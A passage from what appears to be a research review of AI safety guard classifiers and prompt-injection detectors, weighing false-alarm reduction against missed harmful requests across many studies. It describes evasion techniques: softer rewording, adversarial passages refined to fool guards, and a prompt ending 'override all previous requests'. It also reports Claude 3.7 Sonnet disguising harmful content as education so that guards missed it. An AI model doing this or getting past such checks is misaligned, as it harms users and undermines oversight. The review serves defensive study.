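Karne attributes the losses to correlations between style and label in the training data: when a style appears under only one label, the guard learns to use it as a cue for that label. OR-Bench consists of indirectly worded requests on risky subjects, all labeled safe. Persuasion-framed requests and jailbreak wrappers have a similar style, so a guard that has learned to treat that style as safe lets them through.

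The other guards in the table learned different shortcuts, which makes the explanation more convincing. The guard trained on harmful rewrites had indirect wording only in its harmful examples. It flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, against 0.7% of the same prompts in their original wording. Adding harmless rewrites to the training data reduced the 16% to 1.1%. The guard trained on original requests had words such as "kill" only in its harmful examples. It flagged 13.7% of the safe XSTest questions, many of which use such words innocently.

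This account would also explain why recall on the held-out requests held up when the training data included both harmful and harmless rewrites. That guard had seen hundreds of indirect harmful requests from the same rewriting model that produced the test requests, so it had learned that requests in this style can be harmful. Some of those training requests used fictional frames or pretexts, but that evidently wasn't enough to protect recall on the outside persuasion and jailbreak sets, which other people had written in other ways. If Karne had tested only on held-out requests of the training kind, adding OR-Bench would have seemed to cause no loss of recall.

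Two other explanations are possible. The guards with OR-Bench trained on twice as many rows for twice as many steps, which alone might have made them worse. The OR-Bench prompts also taught the guard that dangerous subjects can be harmless, and it might have overlearned that lesson about subjects, rather than one about style. Another of Karne's versions helps test these explanations because it has as much training data as the guard with rewrites plus OR-Bench, but different hard negatives. To make them, Karne took 450 safe requests whose plain wording contains a harm word, as in XSTest's question about killing a Python process, and rewrote each one in the three wordings.

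| Harmless rows added to the guard with rewrites on both sides | Recall, held-out indirect requests | Recall, all 24 outside sets | Safe XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% | 9.4% |
| 1,350 from OR-Bench | 91% | 44% | 8.3% |
| 1,350 harm-word rewrites | 90% | 53% | 6.8% |
| 4,500 harm-word rewrites | 88% | 51% | 6.7% |
| 1,350 harm-word rewrites, with distillation | 88% | 52% | 4.8% |

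The harm-word rewrites cut false alarms on XSTest by more than OR-Bench did, and they lowered outside recall by 2 points instead of 11. Both sets added the same number of rows, so neither the amount of data nor the length of training explains the difference. Both also include prompts with risky vocabulary that are labeled safe. But each harm-word request appears in blunt, direct and indirect wording, as do the harmful requests, so the classifier can't use wording to tell them apart. Karne didn't measure how indirect the OR-Bench prompts are, and the two sets differ in other ways, such as who wrote them and which subjects they cover. The comparison therefore makes the shortcut explanation the most likely one but doesn't prove it.

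Tripling the number of harm-word requests did not improve the results, as the fourth row shows. Leaving out ordinary prompts altogether was much worse. When Karne used the harm-word rewrites as the only harmless data, the guard flagged 0.3% of the safe XSTest questions. This was the lowest rate of any version, so a developer judging by XSTest alone would have picked this guard. But it scored 7% to 11% of ordinary chat prompts near 1, which raised the threshold for a 1% FPR to 0.9995. At that threshold, the guard caught 40% of the held-out indirect requests and 18% of the outside ones.

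### The repair and its price

The last row of the table is Karne's best compromise, which combines the harm-word rewrites with distillation. In distillation, one model trains to imitate another's outputs, and here the retrained guard imitates its own untouched version on harmless text. For each training row $i$, the loss is

$$L_i = C_i + w\,h_i\,D_i, \qquad D_i = \sum_{k} s_{ik}\log\frac{s_{ik}}{t_{ik}}$$

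Here $C_i$ is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and $h_i$ is 1 for harmless rows and 0 for harmful ones. $D_i$ is a sum over the three verdicts (safe, unsafe, controversial) that grows as the probabilities $s_{ik}$ of the guard in training move away from the probabilities $t_{ik}$ of the untouched guard. Because $h_i$ is 0 for harmful rows, the guard can still raise its scores on them. Karne tried weights $w$ from 0.3 to 10 and found little difference between them.

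The repaired guard caught 88% of the held-out indirect requests, up from 24% before retraining, and 74% of the adversarial requests, up from 68%. It caught 23% of the persuasion-framed requests, almost three times the original guard's rate but 13 points below the rate of the guard retrained with rewrites alone. It also flagged 4.8% of the safe XSTest questions, up from 0.4%.

Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on which harmless text the developer cares about. At a 5% FPR on WildChat, the unrepaired guard flags 8.0% of the safe XSTest questions and catches 62% of the outside requests. At a 2% FPR, the repaired guard flags 8.6% and catches 60%, so the two are about equal on both measures. However, the repaired guard catches 90% of the held-out indirect requests, compared with 62% for the unrepaired guard, and raises fewer than half as many false alarms on ordinary chat.

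The experiment is also a limited test of what developers do. Qwen3Guard hardly flagged XSTest before Karne retrained it, so the hard negatives served to undo over-flagging that the retraining had caused. Developers more often start with a guard that already flags too much and add harmless look-alikes to make it flag less. Karne did not test such a guard, or one trained on OR-Bench without also training on harmful requests.

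Karne repeated five of the versions on Llama Guard 3, with similar and often stronger results. Training on harmful rewrites raised recall on the held-out indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of indirectly worded harmless prompts. Adding harmless rewrites reduced that to 1.3%. Training also increased false flags on XSTest more than it had for Qwen3Guard. The guard trained on both kinds of rewrites flagged 30% of the safe questions, and the repaired one flagged 13%. The five versions did not include those with OR-Bench, so the evidence for losses from OR-Bench comes from one guard and one source of hard negatives. The broader pattern, that a guard learns to use a style as a cue when it appears mostly in harmful or mostly in harmless training examples, holds for both guards.

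### Hard negatives for prompt-injection detectors

Shire and Kim (2026) report milder results in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors. They trained two small text classifiers, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, on 27,093 prompts, slightly more than half of them injections. They then trained both again with 419 extra harmless prompts that discuss security in the vocabulary of an attack. They ran each version with five random seeds. The main comparisons all use a fixed threshold of 0.5 rather than a matched false positive rate.

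To measure false alarms, the researchers built a test set of 1,472 harmless prompts about security and model behavior. They wrote 600 of these themselves, including a group of fiction and role-play prompts, and selected the other 872 by topic from public collections. Two annotators independently checked 200 of the prompts and disagreed on one.

| Measure | DeBERTa | DeBERTa + hard negatives | DistilBERT | DistilBERT + hard negatives |
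|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, prompts written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| False alarms, prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on data like the training data | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1 on medical, legal, finance and code prompts | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

The extra prompts almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts. On prompts from public collections, DeBERTa didn't improve, and DistilBERT's improvement varied too much across seeds to be established. Shire and Kim also trained with 100, 200 and 300 extra prompts and found that the number made no consistent difference. They note that they haven't tested hard negatives drawn from the public collections. When they ran the original detectors at the retrained detectors' thresholds, false alarms barely changed, so the gain came from the training data.

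The claim that hard negatives do no harm in ordinary use is based on the unchanged F1 on familiar data. On prompts from four specialized fields, both detectors' F1 fell. Shire and Kim call the drop modest and don't say whether it came from lower recall or more false alarms. Half of that test set is injections, so F1 equals $2r/(1+r+f)$, where $r$ is recall and $f$ is the FPR. If the FPR stayed the same, the drops correspond to about 2 or 3 points of recall for DeBERTa and 4 or 5 for DistilBERT. If the hard negatives lowered the FPR there, as one would expect, the loss of recall was larger. Both F1 drops are only slightly bigger than the variation between seeds, so chance could account for some or all of them.

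The benchmark also contains 405 disguised attacks, in which letters are replaced with digits or look-alike characters, or invisible characters are inserted. The original detectors caught about 99% of them. Shire and Kim report no figure for the retrained detectors. They also report no figure for a further test that buries prompts in surrounding text or wraps them in a data format. The training data contains the same disguises, so even a good result would be weak evidence that the detectors catch unfamiliar ones.

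The experiment does show clearly where the remaining false alarms come from. Among prompts from public collections, Shire and Kim marked those that assign the model a persona, ask it to imagine a situation, or tell it to run something. Before the extra training, DeBERTa flagged 59% of the marked prompts and 25% of the rest, so harmless prompts framed as fiction or role-play are among those it is most likely to block. Raising the threshold wouldn't stop it from blocking many of them, because it gave about a third of the harmless security prompts a score of 0.9 or more. With F1 held at 0.95 or higher, its lowest achievable false-alarm rate on the public prompts was 23%.

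### The claim that over-flagging can be cured for free

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, noticed that prompt-injection detectors often flag a harmless sentence because it contains a word such as "ignore". To measure this, they built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three words typical of attacks. They found these words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and in ordinary prompts, then had the language model GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences around them. One detector from Meta flagged 99% of the sentences.

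In a training method they call "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", Li and Liu use a detector's own output to find its biases. They first trained a detector on about 61,000 harmless prompts and 15,700 injections, then ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged pointed to a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of those tokens, and Li and Liu added the sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

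| Training | Attacks caught | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra sentences | 76.0% | 35.7% | 18.6% |
| With the extra sentences | 77.4% | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| With an earlier method for reducing shortcuts | 65.5% | 13.3% | not given |

Li and Liu did not match the detectors' FPRs, but this doesn't matter much for the first two rows because the retrained detector caught more attacks and flagged fewer harmless prompts of both kinds. Lowering its threshold until it flagged as many harmless prompts as the old one could only increase the number of attacks it caught. The 1.4-point gain could be chance, but on these attacks there was clearly no loss like Karne's. In the last row, an earlier method for weakening shortcuts reduced false alarms on NotInject by about as much but lowered recall by 10 points, so two detectors with nearly the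 same false-alarm rate can differ a lot in how many attacks they miss.

The size of the reduction in false alarms is more doubtful. Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini with the same instructions to write both the extra training sentences and the NotInject sentences. Flags fell by 23 points on NotInject but by only 4 on the other harmless prompts. Shire and Kim later found that hard negatives fixed false alarms on prompts that resembled them but not on most others, which suggests that the 4-point drop is the better guide to real traffic.

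### Why the results differ

Injection detectors and topic guards detect different things, which probably explains part of the disagreement. An injection contains an instruction that tries to override the application's own, and a harmless question about security normally doesn't. Hard negatives can teach an injection detector not to treat the word "ignore" alone as an attack, while the overriding instruction remains a reliable sign of one. A harmful request framed as educational differs from a harmless one in its purpose, which the wording may not reveal at all.

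A good hard negative for a topic guard may be a bad one for an injection detector. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) criticizes WildGuardTest for labeling one prompt a jailbreak. The prompt asks about translating a historical novel for a class assignment, has the model play a renowned linguist, and ends by telling it to override all previous requests. Datta and Rajasekar, who built injection detectors for a security company, consider the label a mistake because the purpose is academic. The prompt is harmless for a topic guard and would make a good hard negative. But an injection detector should flag the final instruction, so training it on this prompt as safe could teach it to miss attacks.

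The studies also tested for lost recall on different kinds of data. Li and Liu measured it on two existing collections of attacks, neither written to resemble the new harmless sentences. Shire and Kim measured F1 mostly on data like their training data and saw a drop only on data that differed from it. Karne's guard with rewrites and OR-Bench also did well on familiar data but failed on persuasion-framed requests. An experiment that checks recall only on familiar attacks will tend to find that hard negatives don't reduce it.

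Test sets with only one label can hide a detector's reliance on style. Of the nine benchmarks that Datta and Rajasekar use, the three parts of NotInject and a set of 971 WildGuard prompts contain only harmless text, and another contains only attacks. A detector can raise few false alarms on harmless text in one style and catch most attacks in another just by telling the styles apart. To detect this shortcut, a test set needs harmful and harmless items in the same style, as in Schwarz's paired requests.

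The effect of hard negatives also depends on whether the training data included harmful counterparts to them. Li and Liu's detector had learned to associate trigger words with attacks because those words were common in its 15,700 training injections. Their extra sentences added the same words under the safe label, so the words appeared under both labels. Karne's harm-word rewrites did the same for risky vocabulary, and outside recall fell by 2 points. Karne had no harmful requests written to match the OR-Bench prompts, and adding those prompts caused the larger loss of recall.

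The studies also differ in how many hard negatives they used, which none of them discusses. OR-Bench prompts made up half of the harmless rows in Karne's experiments, compared with about 3% in Shire and Kim's (419 prompts) and under 2% in Li and Liu's (1,000 sentences). Karne also adjusted a finished guard with a few thousand rows, while the other two teams trained their detectors on tens of thousands. A developer who mixes a small number of hard negatives into a large and varied training set might lose far less recall than Karne's guards did. It remains unknown how many one-sided negatives it takes to reduce recall on framed requests, because Shire and Kim varied the number of hard negatives but tracked only false alarms, and Karne tried only one quantity of OR-Bench prompts.

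## Experiments that loosen the threshold or the policy

Developers can also reduce false alarms without retraining the guard. Each text keeps the same score, and developers change only how they act on it. The simplest change is to raise the threshold. If the guard has a middle label for doubtful text, developers can treat that label as safe instead of unsafe. They can also use a tiered gate, which blocks requests with high scores and admits those with low scores. The protected model replies to the requests in between, but a guard checks each reply before the user sees it.

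Counting the middle label as safe, like raising the threshold, can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. A tiered gate can lower or raise recall, because its second check may stop replies to requests that a single gate would have admitted.

### A tiered gate in place of a single one

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, compared the two designs. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a developer-written question, here whether a text is harmful. It screened requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that answered 73% of the harmful test prompts without a guard. The harmful prompts were 520 from AdvBench, a set first used to study attacks on models' safety training, and the 200 unsafe ones from XSTest. The 250 safe XSTest prompts were the harmless set.

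The single gate blocked a request if Jev scored it at 0.5 or more. The tiered gate blocked requests at 0.9 or more and admitted those below 0.3. For requests in between, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote a reply, and Jev scored the reply without the request. The gate withheld replies that scored 0.5 or more.

With the tiers, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts fell from 10.8% to 4.0%. The share of AdvBench prompts answered rose by only one prompt, from 0.4% to 0.6%. But the share of harmful XSTest prompts answered rose from 7.5% to 18.5%, or from 15 prompts to 37.

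The table also includes other settings on the same prompts. The gate at 0.90 is the tiered gate with its second check switched off, so it has a single threshold. The AdvBench figures for the gate at 0.765 and for the second pair of tiers are derived from the study's pooled results.

| Setting | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
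| No guard | 1.2% | 89.0% | 67.1% |
| Single gate at 0.50 | 10.8% | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| Single gate at 0.765 | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0.8% |
| Single gate at 0.90 | 1.6% | 21.0% | 1.0% |
| Tiers at 0.30 and 0.90 | 4.0% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
| Tiers at 0.60 and 0.80 | 4.0% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

AdvBench shows little of the increase in missed harmful requests because Jev gives nearly all of the AdvBench prompts very high scores. They averaged 0.98, and only 10 of the 520 scored below 0.9, so any threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 catches nearly all of them. Harmful XSTest prompts averaged 0.87, and 49 of the 200 scored below 0.9. A developer who tested on AdvBench alone would conclude that the tiers cut false refusals by more than half, with only one more harmful prompt answered. Pooling the two sets also obscures the increase, because AdvBench supplies 72% of the harmful prompts. The pooled share of harmful prompts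 answered rose only from 2.4% to 5.6%.

The harmful requests that get missed are those with borderline scores from Jev, but a borderline score doesn't mean a request is only mildly harmful. One unsafe XSTest prompt, which asks how to snipe a local politician, scored 0.47 and got past both designs. With a higher threshold, the guard misses the harmful requests it would have flagged with the least confidence, and Karne's threshold sweep suggests that these often include softly worded ones.

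The second check did little to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Jev withheld 6 of the 43 replies to harmless XSTest prompts that it reviewed (14%) and 5 of the 33 replies to harmful ones (15%). The single gate had admitted a harmless question about staging a massacre for a TV show, but Jev withheld the reply. It released the reply to a question about where to find people to shoot.

This helps explain why a single gate did as well as the tiered one once Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose its threshold for the same target. At a threshold of 0.765, it also refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts, and it answered fewer harmful XSTest prompts than the original tiers did. A search over all the thresholds of the tiered gate then put the tiers slightly ahead, at 12.5%. But both searches used the same 970 prompts that supplied the scores, which makes the results look better than they should.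 In a fairer test, the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of the harmless ones to be refused, and tested both designs on the rest. On those prompts, each refused 14% of the harmless ones and answered 2.8% of the harmful ones. The search had set the tiers' two input thresholds to the same number, which makes the tiered gate work as a single one.

The figures for harmful prompts answered probably overstate the harm. A prompt counted as answered if the user received a reply containing none of 14 refusal phrases, whatever else it said. One of the researchers read 40 such replies from the unguarded model and judged 34 of them harmful. Replies that passed the second check are probably harmful less often, because Jev had already scored them as harmless, but the audit didn't cover them. The small target model refused little by itself, so most of the guard's misses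 became answers. A larger model with better safety training would refuse some of those requests, so the same change to the gate would do less harm, although the guard's recall would be no better.

### Counting a middle label as safe

Like Qwen3Guard, the guard that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built in *Reasoning Shield* has a middle label. It checks the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and labels it safe, potentially harmful or harmful. "Potentially harmful" covers text that hints at a harmful method without giving the details needed to carry it out. The guard flags such text in strict mode but not in permissive mode.

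They compared the modes on final answers from WildGuardTest and from BeaverTails, another set of labeled questions and answers. They report precision and recall but not the FPR. Their samples from both sets were half harmful and half harmless. If the comparison used those samples, the FPR is $f = r(1-p)/p$, where $r$ is recall and $p$ is precision.

| Test set | Mode | Precision | Recall | FPR (calculated) |
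|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Strict | 83% | 88% | 18% |
| WildGuardTest | Permissive | 96% | 72% | 3% |
| BeaverTails | Strict | 82% | 84% | 18% |
| BeaverTails | Permissive | 91% | 66% | 7% |

On WildGuardTest's 150 harmful and 150 harmless answers, the permissive mode raises about 23 fewer false flags but misses about 24 more harmful answers. On BeaverTails, it raises about 18 fewer false flags but misses 28 more harmful answers. F1 falls on both sets, although it would rise on traffic where harmful answers are very rare, as in the invented example at the start.

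The middle label, "potentially harmful", also seems to collect framed text, such as fiction. Li and colleagues found that in strict mode the guard tends to flag fictional violence and erotica, so a permissive setting helps novelists. But the guard is least accurate on this label, classifying 82% of such reasoning traces correctly, against 99% of plainly harmful ones. Many of the errors came from models that hedged with phrases such as "theoretically speaking", which led the guard to call a risky trace safe. The guard also made the opposite error, calling safe educational discussions of sensitive topics risky. Older guards had the same difficulty, catching only 4% to 36% of the unsafe short reasoning traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers noticed that Claude had framed harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping content that someone could misuse.

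Guard classifiers have offered a choice of leniency since at least 2024, when the Aegis guards were released in permissive and defensive versions. Li and colleagues ran both on their reasoning traces. On traces from open models, the defensive version had an average F1 of 73.6% and the permissive one 64.3%. On traces from commercial models, the averages were 54.9% and 53.9%, respectively. These averages don't show how much recall the permissive version gave up.

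### Recovering recall from Qwen3Guard's F1 scores

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also gives only F1 when it compares the guard's strict and loose modes on more than a dozen English, Chinese and multilingual test sets. We can still work out recall exactly on some sets and within limits on others.

Write $F$ for F1, $r$ for recall and $x$ for the number of false flags per harmful item in the test set. Then

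$$F = \frac{2r}{1+r+x}$$

On sets with only harmful prompts, such as SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, $x$ is zero and $r = F/(2-F)$. On a mixed set $x$ may be above zero, so $F/(2-F)$ is a lower bound on recall.

For the loose mode there is also an upper limit. Loose mode flags nothing that strict mode doesn't, so it can't have more false flags than strict mode. Strict mode's recall can't exceed 1, so its score $F_s$ caps those false flags at $x \le 2/F_s - 2$. Putting this into the formula for the loose mode's score $F_l$ gives

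$$\frac{F_l}{2-F_l} \;\le\; r_{\text{loose}} \;\le\; \frac{F_l}{2-F_l}\left(\frac{2}{F_s}-1\right)$$

This assumes that the Qwen team scored both modes from the same verdicts. The table applies it to the largest version of the guard, which has 8 billion parameters. RTP-LX is a multilingual set of toxic prompts.

| Prompts | F1, strict | F1, loose | Recall, strict | Recall, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
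| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99% | 95% |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100% | 97% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80% or more | 75% to 94% |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 84% or more | 61% to 73% |
| RTP-LX, English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 85% or more | 60% to 70% |
| RTP-LX, Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 79% or more | 28% to 35% |

The loose mode lowers recall by 3 or 4 points on the two sets of openly harmful prompts, by at least 11 on Aegis, and by at least 44 on the Arabic prompts. WildGuardTest contains the jailbreak-style prompts that matter most here, but the bounds on its drop in recall are too wide to tell whether the drop was small or large. The precision and recall behind these scores would show which it was.

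How many of the extra misses are mistakes depends on how "harmful" is defined. The Qwen team argues that test sets follow different policies, and that the Aegis labels are strict while those of OpenAI's moderation set are lenient. On the OpenAI set, the loose mode raises F1 from 68.8 to 81.3. If an operator accepts some content in the middle category, a guard that lets it through is working as intended, even though a strict test set scores it as a miss. But the middle label also covers text that the guard couldn't classify, so an operator who treats the label as safe lets that text through too.

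Having two modes also makes headline averages look better than they would with a single mode. The published average of 90.0 across seven English prompt sets uses the higher-scoring mode on each set. Over the same sets, the strict mode averages 86.2 and the loose mode 86.3, while PolyGuard, a rival guard with only one mode, averages 87.0.

### Guards fitted to one standard of harm

Raising a guard's threshold makes it stop flagging the mildest cases first only if its score tracks how harmful a text is. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies, which human annotators sorted into five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. The strict standard counts everything above benign as harmful. The moderate standard also allows low severity, and the loose one counts only the top two levels as harmful. For each standard, the researchers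 tuned every guard's threshold on separate validation data to get the best F1.

| F1 on prompts | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Flagging every prompt (calculated) | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Ding and colleagues present Qwen3Guard's F1 drop from 83.0 to 67.1 as a sign that guards are brittle when the standard changes, but much of the drop could come from the change in the share of harmful prompts. They make up 50% of the test set under the strict standard and 25% under the loose one, and F1 falls as harmful prompts get rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate (FPR) stay the same. A guard with 85% recall and a 20% FPR would score about 83 on the first mix and about 70 on the second.

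Comparing guards under the same standard avoids this problem, since each guard faces the same mix. FlexGuard, the researchers' own guard, leads Qwen3Guard by 1 point under the strict standard, 8 under the moderate one and 11 under the loose one. So Qwen3Guard seems to fit a strict standard better, and moving its threshold doesn't eliminate the difference.

The likely reason is that a guard trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels produces a score for its confidence that a request is unsafe, not for how severe the harm would be. A crude insult can score 0.99 because it is an obvious violation, while a vague question about weapons scores 0.6. If the operator raises the threshold to allow insults, the weapons question gets through first. Shire and Kim found a related limit when they swept the threshold in *PIDS-Bench*, where many harmless prompts scored too high for any reasonable threshold to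 allow them.

FlexGuard tries to fix this in training. A large language model scored each training example from 0 to 100 against a written description of the severity levels, and the researchers then rescaled the scores so that safe-labeled examples fell between 0 and 40 and unsafe ones between 40 and 100. The guard learned to reproduce these scores, and the operator picks a cut-off such as 20, 40 or 60. The benchmark result is promising, but the benchmark favors FlexGuard because it follows the same severity scheme as the training scores. On five public sets of prompts, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose mode both averaged 84.0.

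Llama Guard 3's F1 score of 66.7 under the strict standard is exactly what a guard would get by flagging every prompt, and its tuned threshold almost certainly made it do that. When half of the test items are harmful, tuning for F1 can favor a threshold that flags everything.

### Loosening the written policy

Some guards let operators change the definition of harm. Alibaba's guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) accepts instructions at run time that add a category of harm or redefine an existing one, and its developers trained it on examples in which the correct label changes with the instruction. A hospital could then allow detailed questions about overdoses while other operators keep blocking them. Counting missed harmful requests is harder after a policy change than after a threshold change, because each new policy needs its own labels.

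Operators can adjust older filters by lengthening or shortening their word lists. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tested a filter for dangerous biology with three lists on 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts. With the longest list, it caught 22 harmful prompts and blocked 13 harmless ones. The middle list caught 18 and blocked 2, and the shortest caught 13 and blocked 1. The first cut to the list removed 11 false alarms but added 4 misses, while the second removed 1 false alarm and added 5 misses. Sixty prompts are too few for exact rates, but the pattern fits a typical ROC curve. Loosening a guard that flags far too much removes many false alarms with little loss of recall at first, but further steps lose more recall for each false alarm removed.

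### Thresholds that drift after a model update

Updating the protected model can also loosen a probe's operating point, because the probe's scores change while its threshold stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim trained probes on one version of a model, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next version. They tested 18 combinations of update and dataset.

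Nine of the combinations used base models, mostly followed by their instruction-tuned release, and the probe's FPR at least doubled in eight of them. In the other nine, which covered later releases and training steps, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks prompts, never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the changes in FPR.

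The one large drop in recall, from 74% to 37%, came when Mistral replaced version 0.1 of its 7B instruction-tuned model with version 0.2. The AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Someone who tracked only false alarms would have seen the change as an improvement, because the FPR dropped to about a twentieth of its former value.

Before some of the updates, the probes already caught only 37% to 42% of the harmful prompts from Aegis 2.0 at a 1% FPR, despite AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.92. After an update, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first group of nine. This needs no new labels, but it controls only the FPR, so checking recall still requires harmful prompts. Text guards that screen requests don't have this drift, because updating the protected model doesn't change the text they read.

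### From a sweep to real traffic

A sweep measures error rates on fixed sets of prompts, but the number of harmful requests a looser threshold admits in service also depends on what people send. In Jev's results, raising the single gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of AdvBench prompts answered by 0.6 points and the share of harmful XSTest prompts answered by 13.5 points. If nine in ten harmful requests were as blunt as AdvBench and the rest resembled the harmful XSTest prompts, the change would increase the overall share answered by about 2 points. With the proportions reversed, the increase would be about 12 points. A developer can't tell from the sweep which mix is closer to the requests people actually send.

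The benefit is equally uncertain, because few ordinary requests resemble XSTest's safe prompts. A drop in refusals from 10.8% to 4.0% on XSTest might spare many users of a crime-writing tool from mistaken refusals, but hardly any users of a spreadsheet assistant.

The mix of requests can also change in response to the guard. Someone whose blunt request is blocked can ask again in softer words, and Karne's tests suggest that this sharply lowers the chance of a flag. A fixed test set counts only the first attempt.

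## Comparisons of many guards on both kinds of error

When researchers run many finished guards on the same test, the guards that flag less harmless text generally miss more harmful text. But some guards make fewer errors of both kinds than others, and a guard that looks lenient on one test set can look over-cautious on another.

### Harmful posts and their harmless twins

The fullest data come from *Poly-Guard*, which reports both recall and the FPR for 19 guards on the same texts. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, including the rules of Instagram and Discord, and had language models with weak safety training write texts that break them. A model then rewrote each harmful text with as few edits as possible to change its purpose to awareness, defense, education or satire. These rewrites are the harmless half of the test, so the FPR measures how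 often a guard flags sensitive material that serves a harmless purpose.

The table gives averages over the risk categories of two platforms. Granite Guardian is IBM's guard. Aegis is Nvidia's, and the table includes both the permissive and defensive versions mentioned earlier.

| Guard | Recall, Instagram | FPR, Instagram | Recall, Discord | FPR, Discord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 12.1% | 3.3% | 14.7% | 2.8% |
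| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 26.6% | 8.0% | 60.6% | 22.5% |
| Aegis, permissive | 50.0% | 7.2% | 62.9% | 12.9% |
| Aegis, defensive | 73.0% | 19.7% | 81.1% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 76.8% | 21.1% | 87.8% | 35.9% |
| WildGuard | 85.5% | 37.9% | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Granite Guardian, 3B | 85.4% | 52.7% | 88.3% | 56.5% |

Guards that raise fewer false alarms mostly catch less harmful content. On Instagram, the rank correlation between recall and the false positive rate is 0.86 across 17 guards, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the guards in the same order. This excludes OpenAI's two moderation services, whose published false positive rates on Instagram are identical although their recall differs, which looks like a copying error. The correlation rises to 0.94 without the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which did no better than guessing because it flagged 44%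 of both the harmful and the harmless posts.

On Instagram, each of six of the 17 guards does worse on both errors than at least one other guard. WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3B catch the same share of harmful posts there, but Granite Guardian flags 53% of the harmless posts and WildGuard 38%. The permissive version of Aegis catches nearly twice as many harmful posts as Bedrock with slightly fewer false alarms, and it also does better than Bedrock on both errors on X, Reddit and Discord.

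The two Aegis versions come closest to showing the effect of leniency alone, because they are variants of one guard. Across the four platforms, the permissive version's FPR is 9 to 15 points lower than the defensive version's, and its recall is 18 to 23 points lower. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, it misses 1.3 to 2.2 additional harmful posts for each false positive it avoids.

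Each new version of Meta's Llama Guard flagged more Instagram posts. From version 1 to version 4, recall rose from 20% to 35%, 45% and 51%, while the FPR rose from 1.5% to 3.4%, 6.6% and 15.7%. On all four platforms, the sum of the FPR and the FNR is higher for version 4 than for the 8B model of version 3, so the newer guard separates these harmful and harmless posts less well.

### Whether guards prefer to miss

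Poly-Guard concludes that guards have a conservative bias, meaning that they tolerate misses to avoid false alarms. Across the social media tests, average precision is 0.70 and average recall is 0.48. In a test set that is half harmful, precision is higher than recall exactly when missed harmful texts outnumber false alarms.

On Instagram, that is true of 15 of the 17 guards. On Discord, it is true of only 11, and the other six are the guards with the highest recall. The average also includes guards that flag almost nothing. The first version of MDJudge, for example, caught 0.7% of the harmful Instagram posts, and the share of harmless posts it flagged rounded to 0.000. The bias therefore holds on average, but not for the guards that work best on this material.

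A high miss rate can also come from the categories a guard covers rather than from its developer's preference. Azure's filter and OpenAI's older moderation service both had a recall of zero on the finance texts, which cover offenses such as insider trading and money laundering, while Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of them. Google's ShieldGemma covers only four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A guard without a category for financial crime will miss it even at a strict threshold.

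Guards with similar error rates on unaltered text can also miss very different shares of harmful text when someone tries to evade them. The researchers took harmful texts that five of the strongest guards had all flagged, and added passages meant to mislead the guards, such as a false claim that the list of risk categories had changed. An algorithm refined the passages using the guards' responses. WildGuard let through 20% of the altered texts on average, GPT-4o 65%, the defensive Aegis 68%, the second version of MDJudge 78%, and Granite Guardian 5B 93%. Yet the last four had FPRs on Instagram within 3 percentage points of one another.

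### The same guards on another test set

*TRACE* tests 18 guards on prompts, on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and on final replies. Its 1,993 prompts are in English and Chinese. The harmful ones come from S-Eval, a test set with nine risk categories and ten attack strategies, and the harmless ones from WildChat. Four models, two of them altered so that they rarely refuse, answered the prompts, which gave 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and reply. Three other language models labeled each part by majority vote, and people settled cases where no model could quote evidence for its label.

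The guards fall into three groups:

| Tendency | Guards |
|---|---|
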